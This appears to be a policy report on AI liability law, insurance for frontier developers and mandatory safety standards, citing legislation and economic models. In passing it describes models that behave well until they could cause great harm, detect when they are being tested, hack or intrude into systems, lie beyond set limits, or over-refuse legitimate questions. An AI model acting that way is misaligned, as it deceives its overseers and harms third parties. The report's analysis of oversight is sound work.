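Suppose a fault has a 1 percent chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 0.001 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $500,000 from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe. A developer that expects to pay only for the accident ignores nearly all of that harm. To make the developer take account of the rest, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the accident happened, since 1 percent of $10 billion is $100 million.

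One difficulty is that the punitive award in this invented case is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. A legislature might give courts clearer authority to exceed that ratio, but the limit comes from the Constitution.

The court would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If it judged the catastrophe ten times as likely, the award would rise to $100 billion. Estimates of the danger from AI vary by more than a factor of ten, and a jury has no better way to choose among them than the experts do.

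The proposal also depends on small accidents giving warning of large ones. A developer could prevent the minor accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident looks like the kind of warning Weil has in mind. But if a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, there would be no earlier accident for which a court could award punitive damages.

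Van der Merwe and colleagues raise a different problem that would affect any form of liability. Each company decides how much risk to take based on its own estimate of the danger, so the companies that move fastest may be those that most underestimate it. The threat of damages will do little to slow a company that believes its model is safe.

The case for strict liability is stronger than the case for very large punitive awards. Strict liability would not require anyone to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. The case is strongest for harm to third parties during training and testing, where the developer controls the system and the victim did nothing to invite the risk. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*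 (2026).

### Europe's two directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, according to Mondaq's survey. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Companies that substantially modify an AI system can also be liable under it.

A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, a court may presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. This could considerably help victims harmed by models that even their developers cannot fully explain.

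Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a third-party company whose servers an AI agent attacked would need another legal basis for its claim.

A second measure, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered fault-based claims. Material Tech's *Who's Liable for AI Harms* describes it as a way for consumers to sue over damage caused by the fault or omission of AI developers, providers or users. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend mainly on national law.

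### The proposals in Congress

The nearest American counterpart to Europe's product rules is the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and make developers liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous products. For a design claim, the plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible.

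Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all sue. Developers could not use contract terms to limit their liability unreasonably. If a developer were insolvent or outside the court's reach, the business using its AI might have to pay in its place. That would give business customers a reason to check how safe a developer's models are and whether the developer could pay a large judgment.

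The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. This could help existing victims, but it cannot change the precautions a company took years ago. States could keep their own stronger protections.

Hawley's newer bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, deals with hacking. He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on October 1, 2026. Federal hacking law generally requires intent, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agents were doing. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and did not install reasonable safeguards. A business that knowingly ran an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage.

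This bill's standard for developers is close to negligence, but Murphy says the heads of AI companies could go to prison. A company might accept a risk of damages in return for $200 million in extra business. Its chief executive may be less willing to accept a risk of prison, which shareholders can't share. The threat of prison could therefore be more effective, or it could lead executives to avoid learning what their agents can do, although the words "had reason to know" limit how much ignorance would help them.

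At the September hearing, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee stressed the need to compete with China. In the worked example, the $200 million might go to a Chinese developer that took no such precaution. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this by requiring foreign developers, before they offer AI systems in the United States, to appoint an agent there who can receive lawsuits. This requirement would not affect their sales elsewhere.

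On October 7, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Her draft addresses the externality more directly than the other proposals in Congress. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a wider framework for catastrophic AI risks (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna had called in September for liability and criminal penalties for companies, and for certification of new models, Semafor reported.

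Another federal proposal, the Trump America AI Act, would set a general duty of care requiring developers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). It was released as a discussion draft in March 2026. Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill would instead reduce liability by giving developers immunity when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products. In return, PYMNTS reports, developers would have to publish key design specifications and a model card, which describes the model. Professionals might then choose tools more carefully, but developers would have less reason to make those tools safer than professionals demand.

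As of mid-October, Congress had not passed a federal AI law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. In November, Dickinson Wright still described the Hawley–Murphy bill as pending and found no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

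Democrats will then control both chambers. They are preparing legislation on company liability and advanced AI testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relies on Reuters. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto the legislation. Democrats would struggle to override him because their 56 Senate seats are well short of the required two-thirds majority.

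## When does liability fail to deter, and can insurance repair it?

Shavell's result, that liability leads a developer to take the right amount of care, assumes that victims can sue successfully, that the developer can pay them, and that the people in charge weigh small risks correctly. When any of these fails, the developer acts as if its model could do less harm than it can.

### When damages exceed a company's assets

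Suppose a company has $5 billion in assets and its model may cause a $20 billion accident. The victims could collect only $5 billion, so the company counts only a quarter of the harm when it decides how careful to be. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award.

In the earlier worked example, a $100 million precaution against a $20 billion accident saved a solvent developer $120 million in expected damages. The same precaution saves the company with $5 billion only $30 million, so that company skips it even if it has no rivals. The company also has no financial reason to keep a very large accident from becoming larger. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the company would pay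 nothing more for further deaths.

The basic calculation slightly overstates the problem. After an accident, victims can't collect money the company has already spent on precautions, so precautions are in effect a little cheaper for a judgment-proof company. Trout notes that this matters less the rarer the accident. If the chance of an accident is 1 percent, the discount is about one cent on the dollar.

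A more important correction is that the owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. For an AI start-up that investors expect to grow quickly, those profits may be worth far more than its current assets.

### Could frontier developers pay $20 billion?

Trout asks which AI companies could survive an unexpected $20 billion liability. He chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company.

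Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay large damages awards, since each has net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Their yearly revenue was about $30 million and $100 million respectively, according to Trout's figures from 2025. Much of what they own is algorithms and staff knowledge, which a court could not easily turn into cash.

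OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost about $5 billion, but investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, and investors valued it at about $60 billion. Trout thought both might be able to raise the money, unless the disaster frightened investors away.

Both companies now appear better able to pay. Anthropic has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an amount equal to three-quarters of the yearly revenue Trout reported. The head of the AI insurer Testudo said that the biggest AI companies had enough cash to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sold it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Neither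 report shows that OpenAI or Anthropic could pay $20 billion. Both plan to sell shares to the public, which would require them to publish audited accounts and make their ability to pay much easier to judge.

Trout had previously argued that inability to pay was the industry's main problem, but to his surprise, he now concludes that it is not. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share and the neglect of safety research matter more.

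That intuition is about two people, and the $20 billion figure limits what it can establish. The figure reflects the size of the insurance market rather than the damage AI could do. OpenAI's threshold for severe economic damage is hundreds of billions of dollars, and a $300 billion judgment would have equalled the value investors put on the company in March 2025. Trout is probably right about the largest companies and a $20 billion accident, but inability to pay is still a serious problem for the disasters that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent.

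### Harm that never leads to an award

A rich company may also pay nothing because no victim can bring a successful claim. Suppose a model helps thieves take $100 from each of a million people. The harm is $100 million, but few people would hire a lawyer over $100. A class action could combine their claims, but the victims would still have to show that the model was involved.

Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some harms, such as election interference, don't readily translate into the injuries or property damage that tort law handles best. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for a very large harm because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

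Delay weakens deterrence too. A lawsuit can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and the harm may appear late. Workers exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s often sued decades later. A manager who discounts future costs by 10 percent a year treats a $1 billion judgment 20 years away as a cost of about $150 million today. Most viable claims also settle before judgment, so courts set few precedents that clarify what care developers owe.

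After the worst catastrophes, there might be no court to award damages and nobody to receive them. Weil would address this by making developers pay punitive damages earlier, after smaller accidents. Trout makes a similar argument for insurance. No insurer can cover human extinction, but precautions against smaller catastrophes may also make extinction less likely if the two have related causes.

### Rare disasters and government rescue

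Liability has little effect on executives who ignore the risk. Research on decision-making finds that people tend either to exaggerate very small probabilities or to round them down to zero. Executives who treat a one-in-a-thousand risk as zero will not respond to larger damages, because they expect to pay nothing whatever the award. Others accept that the average company faces a risk but think their own is safer.

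Trout expects these biases to be strong in AI companies because the industry is young, has had no catastrophe to learn from, and includes many start-ups whose founders tolerate unusual risks. Managers also tend to stay in a post for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter. Most research on attitudes to rare losses is about consumers, but Trout cites studies that found the same biases among managers.

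An executive may also take the risk of a disaster seriously but expect the government to pay for part of it. Economists call this charity hazard. The government might rescue the company, help the victims, contain the damage, or offer contracts and cheap loans afterwards. AI companies have more reason to expect such help as politicians come to see them as essential to the economy and national security.

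It is uncertain how much government help AI companies would get after a major accident. Trout looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that the companies responsible initially relied on government emergency services and funds but received little lasting charity. A major AI accident might also provoke harsh regulation instead of a rescue. But Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials want the US government to provide a liability backstop, and CSIS recommends that Congress prepare one for catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb. Such a backstop could itself encourage risk-taking if it charged too little. The US terrorism insurance programme charges insurers essentially flat rates, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that the programme has led them to take more risk than insurers in comparable foreign schemes.

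### How insurance can strengthen or weaken care

An insurer charges for a disaster before it happens. Suppose the law required the company with $5 billion to insure against the whole $20 billion accident. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would equal the expected payout, which in the worked example is $200 million without the precaution and $80 million with it. Spending $100 million on the precaution would then cut the company's premium by $120 million.

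This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the precaution. Otherwise it charges careful and careless companies the same:

| Who pays for the accident | Premium | What the precaution saves the company |
|---|---|---|
| Company, up to its $5 billion | None | $30 million |
| Insurer pays all $20 billion | Lower for careful companies | $120 million |
| Insurer pays all $20 billion | Same for all companies | $0 |
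| Company pays the first $5 billion, insurer the rest | Lower for careful companies | $120 million |
| Company pays the first $5 billion, insurer the rest | Same for all companies | $30 million |

In the third row, the company has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer now pays for everything. Economists call this moral hazard. The last two rows show how to limit it. If coverage begins only after the company's own assets run out, as Weil prefers, insurance preserves the company's existing incentive to be careful and may add to it.

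Besides setting prices, insurers can inspect a company, monitor it continuously, refuse to cover it unless it adopts certain safeguards, or reject a claim if the company broke the terms of its policy. In one US study that Trout cites, drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer.

An insurer may also pay for safety research that no single customer would fund. In the earlier example, four rival developers each declined to spend $30 million on a project that would save them a combined $40 million. One insurer that covered all their losses would save the whole $40 million and could fund the project itself.

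However, insurers can cut their payouts without making anyone safer. They can help a customer avoid blame, for instance by having lawyers keep damaging findings out of the record. Trout also warns that, under negligence rules, a single insurer covering a whole industry may not want to discover better precautions. Courts often judge care by industry practice, so a new safeguard could make every customer that hasn't adopted it look careless. He therefore thinks insurance works better with strict liability, which leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvres.

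Insurance can't replace liability. According to the comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), insurance alone probably will not make companies bear the costs they cause. If victims of election interference can't sue, for example, a liability insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to demand precautions. Insurers also struggle to reduce losses from deliberate crime, which includes many feared misuses of AI.

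Evidence from pollution suggests that insurance reduces harm most where losses are large. Trout reports that insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased harm and at best reduced it a little, while insurance against severe events such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and other computer failures, is the closest precedent for insuring AI, and it is discouraging. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) trace its growth to a 2002 California law that made companies report thefts of personal data. People who learned of a theft sued, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow. Officials hoped insurers would learn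 which security measures worked and charge less to companies that used them.

Insurers mostly did not do this. Many incidents went unreported, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) but not that it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most ended up setting premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before, as in the third row of the table.

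*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers did not foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 and had to double or triple many premiums. It also reports that insurers often lacked reliable records of which safeguards were in place when an attack succeeded, partly because the lawyers they supplied did not want to create evidence that could be used in a lawsuit.

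Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still for insurers. There is less data on AI incidents and less agreement about which safeguards work. Insurers also lack the experts to inspect a model, and they may avoid demanding inspections for fear of losing customers to a less intrusive competitor. Because so many businesses rely on the same few models, one fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore favour laws that require companies to report incidents and test their systems, though they admit that regulators will face many of the same difficulties.

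Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have started to learn. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some safeguards to require, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits insurers' caution with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of the major WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, insurers paid out only about 32 percent of the premiums they earned.

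Schwarcz and Wolff do not dispute that insurers charged enough overall to make a profit, but those profits do not show that customers became harder to hack. Trout acknowledges that crude premiums do little to reward precautions, but argues that they still discourage excessive activity because a company pays more as it grows.

The small number of frontier developers also supports Trout's argument. A cyber insurer has thousands of customers and can't afford to examine each one closely, while an insurer of frontier developers would have only a handful. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention. Schwarcz himself, in earlier work with Kenneth Abraham, accepted that specialised insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses. Trout also points out that an insurer can cheaply test a live AI model, which it can't do with a nuclear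 plant. But models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so an insurer would have the same trouble as the developer in interpreting the results.

### Insurers are excluding AI

Most ordinary business policies predate generative AI, and insurers generally accept that these policies cover it because nothing in them excludes it. But in January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* also describes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley, which applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone.

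CSIS reports that more than 60 US insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from some of their policies. Citing The Information, it adds that state regulators approved over 80 percent of such requests. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to the policies that protect company directors. Directors who lost that protection would risk more of their own money.

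Stewarts, a British law firm, finds in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that few cyber policies exclude AI so far. A business in Hugging Face's position may therefore still be able to claim on its own policy after an attack by an AI agent. The agent's developer is less likely to be covered, because its policies may require a particular kind of system failure or a wrongful act by the company.

Insurers that specialise in AI sell policies with limits of only $25 million to $50 million, according to CSIS. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which is 1.5 percent of the $20 billion in Trout's test.

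If a developer has no insurance, the effect on safety depends on whether it can pay for the harm it causes. A wealthy developer bears the whole cost of an accident, so it has no moral hazard. A judgment-proof developer still considers only part of the harm, its victims can collect less, and no insurer inspects its work.

### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout wants the law to require the few frontier developers to insure against specified catastrophes. Each policy would cover at least about $2 billion and could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The insurer would need a high financial rating. Developers could not use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it would not be an independent check.

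Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. He says he completed the research before joining and that the company did not fund it. His proposal would probably create one dedicated insurer instead of a market for start-ups like his employer, but the company still benefits if policymakers believe insurance can govern AI.

Trout expects few insurers to sell such large policies voluntarily. He would prefer a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. If they failed to form one, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association. Trout thinks this would cost developers more than a mutual would and do less to prevent losses. Insurers told him they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for smaller catastrophe policies. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million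 to $200 million a year.

He contrasts this with a broad mandate requiring many AI businesses to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would spread their attention over many customers, exclude catastrophes if they could, and wait for claims before working out what to charge. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives.

Under the narrow mandate, an insurer that owes at most $2 billion would bear only a tenth of the loss from a $20 billion accident, so it has the same kind of distorted incentive as a judgment-proof company. Trout replies that beyond a certain size, a larger potential loss probably adds little to the effort people make to prevent it. He also values the mandate because it would create an institution whose only job is to think about catastrophes. Insurers have done fairly well with risks they knew about. For example, life insurers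 had planned for pandemics and coped with COVID-19, while insurers that had overlooked their exposure lost heavily.

### Would a mandate relieve the pressure to be first?

Trout acknowledges that premiums alone would not repair liability's failure to deter. In the worked example, the developer would save $120 million on its premium by taking the precaution, but would lose more than that in business to rivals.

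Conditions on coverage could do more. If one insurer covered every frontier developer and refused to cover any that skipped the precaution, none could win business by skipping it. The insurer would in effect impose a common rule. Trout expects this to create a minimum level of safety, though he does not claim the minimum would be high enough.

A mutual insurer might hesitate to set strict conditions for coverage, because its owners would be the companies competing to build larger models. Each would want strict conditions for its rivals, but all might prefer conditions that did not delay their own next models. Developers not subject to the insurance mandate could also continue without meeting the conditions.

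An insurer could instead charge more for larger or faster training, giving developers a direct reason to slow down. But $200 million a year is less than half of what one frontier training run costs in computing power. Even a premium that charged each developer for all the danger it added would not remove the reward for being first. In Gan's model, that case is still far more dangerous than a common rule on pace. Real insurance would achieve less, since no insurer could cover the catastrophe the model describes.

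## What can mandatory standards do that liability cannot, and could they backfire?

A mandatory standard requires developers to take precautions even if no one sues them, they have no insurance, or their insurer doesn't require any. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) bases the choice between liability and regulation on four factors: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each approach costs to administer.

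Shavell thinks the law broadly gets this choice right, because it leaves ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulates serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI is a difficult case because some answers to the four questions favor liability and others favor regulation.

### Four questions, applied to frontier AI

Liability usually makes better use of what developers know than mandatory standards do. A developer knows its own models and safeguards better than any official does, and under liability it can use that knowledge to decide how careful to be. A regulator who can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), the best single standard is the level of care that suits a company posing an average risk. That standard is stricter than the safest companies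 need and too lax for the most dangerous.

An invented example using Shavell's formulas shows how the comparison can go either way. One developer could cause a $0.4 billion accident and another a $19.6 billion accident. For each, the chance of an accident is 1 percent if it spends $100 million on care, 2 percent if it spends $50 million, and so on in inverse proportion. The last column adds both developers' spending to the expected harm:

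| Rule | Safer developer spends | More dangerous developer spends | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal care for each | $20 million | $140 million | $320 million |
| One standard for both | $100 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Strict liability, $5 billion in assets each, every accident leads to a lawsuit | $20 million | $71 million | $388 million |
| Strict liability, $5 billion in assets each, half of accidents lead to a lawsuit | $14 million | $50 million | $484 million |

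Liability does slightly better than the standard if victims always sue, even though the more dangerous developer could pay for only about a quarter of the harm. If victims sue half the time, liability does much worse than the standard.

Developers' better knowledge is a weaker argument for liability when a regulator knows something about the risk that they don't, a case Shavell also considers. A government might, for instance, have secret intelligence about groups seeking biological weapons. If developers underestimate that danger, a standard can correct their mistake.

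Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that any form of liability, not only negligence, gives developers some reason not to investigate or disclose what their models might do. He finds this especially troubling for AI because much of the expertise is inside the companies, and finding out about the risks may be the most urgent task.

Regulation has an advantage over liability for at least the largest accidents, because developers may be unable to pay for the damage. Trout cites strong evidence from environmental law that companies take less care when they couldn't cover the harm they might cause. Ramakrishnan adds that after an accident, a developer facing ruinous damages may race even faster before the court reaches judgment, hoping to earn enough to survive. It would lose little if this caused a second disaster, because it was already heading for bankruptcy.

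Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to fix this within liability law. Frontier developers would share residual liability, much as American insurers cover a failed insurer's claims through associations. Each developer would then have a financial reason to care how safe its rivals are, but together they still could not pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceeded the whole industry's assets.

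The chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. Hugging Face could learn who had attacked it, but victims of AI-assisted fraud often could not learn who had defrauded them. Even a victim who knows the culprit may have no claim. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything. The company spends a great deal to investigate and protect itself, but it cannot recover that money under current tort law.

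Liability costs less to administer than regulation. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) gives the example of a $2,000 sprinkler system that lowers a restaurant's risk of a $100,000 fire from 4 to 1 percent. A regulator who checks every restaurant for sprinklers spends $500 on each. A court makes the same $500 check only after a fire, which happens to 1 percent of restaurants with sprinklers, so it spends an average of $5 on each of them. Random inspections reduce the regulator's costs, but they remain higher than the court's.

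In the earlier example, a $100 million precaution prevents $120 million of expected harm. Society gains $20 million from it, so an inspection has to cost less than that to be worthwhile. Courts would examine the developer only after an accident, which has a 0.4 percent chance of happening, so a trial could cost up to $5 billion and still be worthwhile. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a careful inspection of each probably costs far less than $20 million. Relying on courts instead of inspections would therefore save some money, but little compared with the possible harm.

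Shavell's model generally favours combining standards with liability when lawsuits are uncertain or companies can't pay damages in full. The standard can then be lower than it would be on its own, because the threat of damages leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. If that threat is very weak, liability adds nothing and safety depends on the standard alone. For frontier AI, this suggests a firm minimum standard to guard against catastrophes, plus liability for the many smaller failures that no regulator could list in advance.

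### How a standard removes the penalty for taking care

A rule that makes every rival take the same precaution prevents the $200 million in lost business described in the earlier example, but only if developers obey the rule.

Under strict liability, a developer that broke the rule would still gain $180 million after subtracting the extra damages it expects to pay. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine must exceed $360 million to deter this, or $600 million if there is no liability.

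Lawfare describes a stronger form of regulation, licensing, in which companies need permission before they develop or deploy especially risky systems. A developer that fails to get a licence can't reach the market first, so the regulator doesn't have to estimate how much money speed is worth, as it would to set a fine. Neither fines nor licences stop companies from losing business to rivals outside the law's reach.

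A law that requires only paperwork leaves most of the penalty for taking care in place. Suppose each developer had to publish a description of its precautions, at a cost of $1 million. A developer could comply by truthfully stating that it doesn't take a $100 million precaution, and it would have the same reason to skip that precaution as before.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint about laws that require businesses to write risk assessments before using AI. He argues that these laws add to businesses' workload without settling what counts as responsible use. He would prefer regulators to develop objective, quantitative standards.

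### Five kinds of standard

Standards differ in how directly they make safety work pay:

| Standard | What the developer must do | How it could encourage safety work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing duty | Run certain tests before training or release | Makes ignorance of a danger harder to maintain | Achieves little unless a bad result has consequences |
| Outside audit | Give independent experts access to models, records and staff | Makes neglected safeguards harder to hide | Few experts are both qualified and independent |
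| Disclosure | Publish safety plans and test results | Lets customers, recruits and courts compare developers | Depends on those people responding |
| Incident reporting | Tell a regulator about serious failures and near misses | Lets all developers learn from one company's mistake | Companies that look hardest for failures may report the most |
| Outcome target | Achieve a measured level of safety | Rewards any method that works | Developers may improve the score without improving safety |

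Regulators could reward robustness most directly by setting outcome targets. A regulator might give an outside team a week to get past a model's safeguards against biological weapons, and cap the team's allowed success rate. Anthropic already compares automated attacks with human ones in this way. A regulator could also measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact, how quickly a developer can halt a runaway job, and what share of its training runs the developer monitors.

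These measurements are useful but narrow. A model can resist attacks by refusing legitimate questions as well as harmful ones, so the regulator would also need to test how often it refuses legitimate ones. Models can also increasingly detect when someone is testing them. A regulator cannot determine from any available measurement how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

The rule must also state clearly which models it covers. When xAI's coding model exceeded the company's own limit on lying, xAI said the limit did not apply to coding models. A regulator could reject that argument if the rule clearly covered them.

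Interpretability is harder to reward because there is no agreed measure of how well a developer understands a model. A regulator could plant a hidden fault in a copy of the model and see whether the developer can find and explain it. Researchers already use deliberately misaligned models to evaluate their tools. But a developer could become good at finding planted faults and still miss those that arise naturally in training.

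Requiring a particular interpretability method would be a mistake. A law written in 2023 might have required developers to map combinations of neurons, a technique that later turned out to work no better than simpler methods on many practical tasks.

Audits could encourage interpretability research without requiring a particular method. If a developer could not release a model until an auditor accepted its explanation of why the model misbehaved in a test, better interpretability tools would allow an earlier release. Research that companies now neglect under competitive pressure would then help them compete. Auditors would need the power to delay a release, which METR does not have over Anthropic.

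Ramakrishnan points out that many of the experts who test frontier models used to work for frontier companies and may still own shares in them. The experts also have reason not to offend the companies, because they depend on them for access. A legal right of access would remove that dependence.

Ramakrishnan also suggests ways to make lawsuits reinforce audits. A legislature could allow extra damages against a developer that harms someone and had not hired independent investigators. It could also make directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had not hired such investigators, or had omitted a safeguard that a comparable rival used and that might have prevented the disaster. He doubts that any of this would fully overcome developers' reluctance to look for danger, and concludes that the law must require them to investigate.

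### How a weak rule can lower safety

A standard can also reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that work on the same AI system in turn. A general-purpose producer trains a model and chooses how capable and how safe to make it. A domain specialist, which might sell software to hospitals or law firms, then adapts the model and can improve both its capability and its safety. A safer product earns more revenue, which the companies share, but each pays for its own safety work.

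In the simplest example, they split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. Suppose a law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4. The product already exceeds this, so the law looks harmless.

But the producer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 even if it starts from zero. By the paper's formulas, the producer saves 0.0625 by doing no safety work and loses only 0.05 in revenue because the product's safety falls by 0.1. It therefore does no safety work, and the specialist does just enough to meet the standard. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than it would be with no law.

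Stronger rules for both companies can instead raise safety. If the law requires the producer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies don't do this voluntarily because each pays the full cost of its extra work but receives only half of the added revenue. The law assures each that the other will contribute too. In simulations where the companies could negotiate how to split the revenue, weak rules still sometimes lowered safety, and stronger ones could still benefit both companies.

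Laufer and colleagues prove that, for the type of cost function they use, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire whenever both companies would have invested in safety and performance without a rule. Rules slightly stricter than what the companies already do will benefit both companies if safety work doesn't make performance work much more expensive or much cheaper. A rule on the producer alone never backfires in the model, though one that is too strict can make the producer abandon the product.

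The model leaves out rival producers and harm to third parties, so it can't show how a standard would affect the race between frontier developers. It also assumes the specialist can supply the safety the producer leaves out. A hospital software company can test its product and block some dangerous answers, but it can't retrain a frontier AI model or explain its internal workings. A law that regulated only such companies could therefore do more damage to robustness and interpretability than the model implies. This is a good argument for placing duties on frontier developers as well as the businesses that use their models.

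### Penalties and rewards

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) ask when punishing unsafe developers works better than rewarding safe ones. In their model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. Unsafe development is cheaper and faster, but may cause a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever approach earns more.

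If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster:

- Above 78 percent, developers choose safety without any incentive.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, they would earn more if all were safe, but they race anyway.
- Below 33 percent, they earn more on average by racing, even as a group.

A safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it. It can instead help a safe rival go faster by sharing knowledge or staff. Either choice also slows the developer itself.

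In the middle range of risk, punishment usually reduces unsafe development at least as much as rewards do, and it can help even when it slows the punisher as much as the rival. Rewards do better only when they slow the giver a lot but speed up the recipient considerably more. In the lowest range, punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher little can hold back innovation too much, because safe developers win even though the group would have gained more from speed. Rewards don't cause this problem. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and strong penalties when it is clearly high.

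That advice probably favours speed too much for frontier AI. In the model, a 30 percent chance of disaster is worth taking because a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. If the model also included harm to the public, the range in which punishment slows innovation too much would be smaller.

The paper also studies developers who punish or reward each other, whereas a regulator could delay an unsafe developer's next release or review a safe developer's models faster. Both measures would affect developers' speed, which matters more in this model than the smaller profits they earn along the way.

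### Capture, compliance costs and obsolete rules

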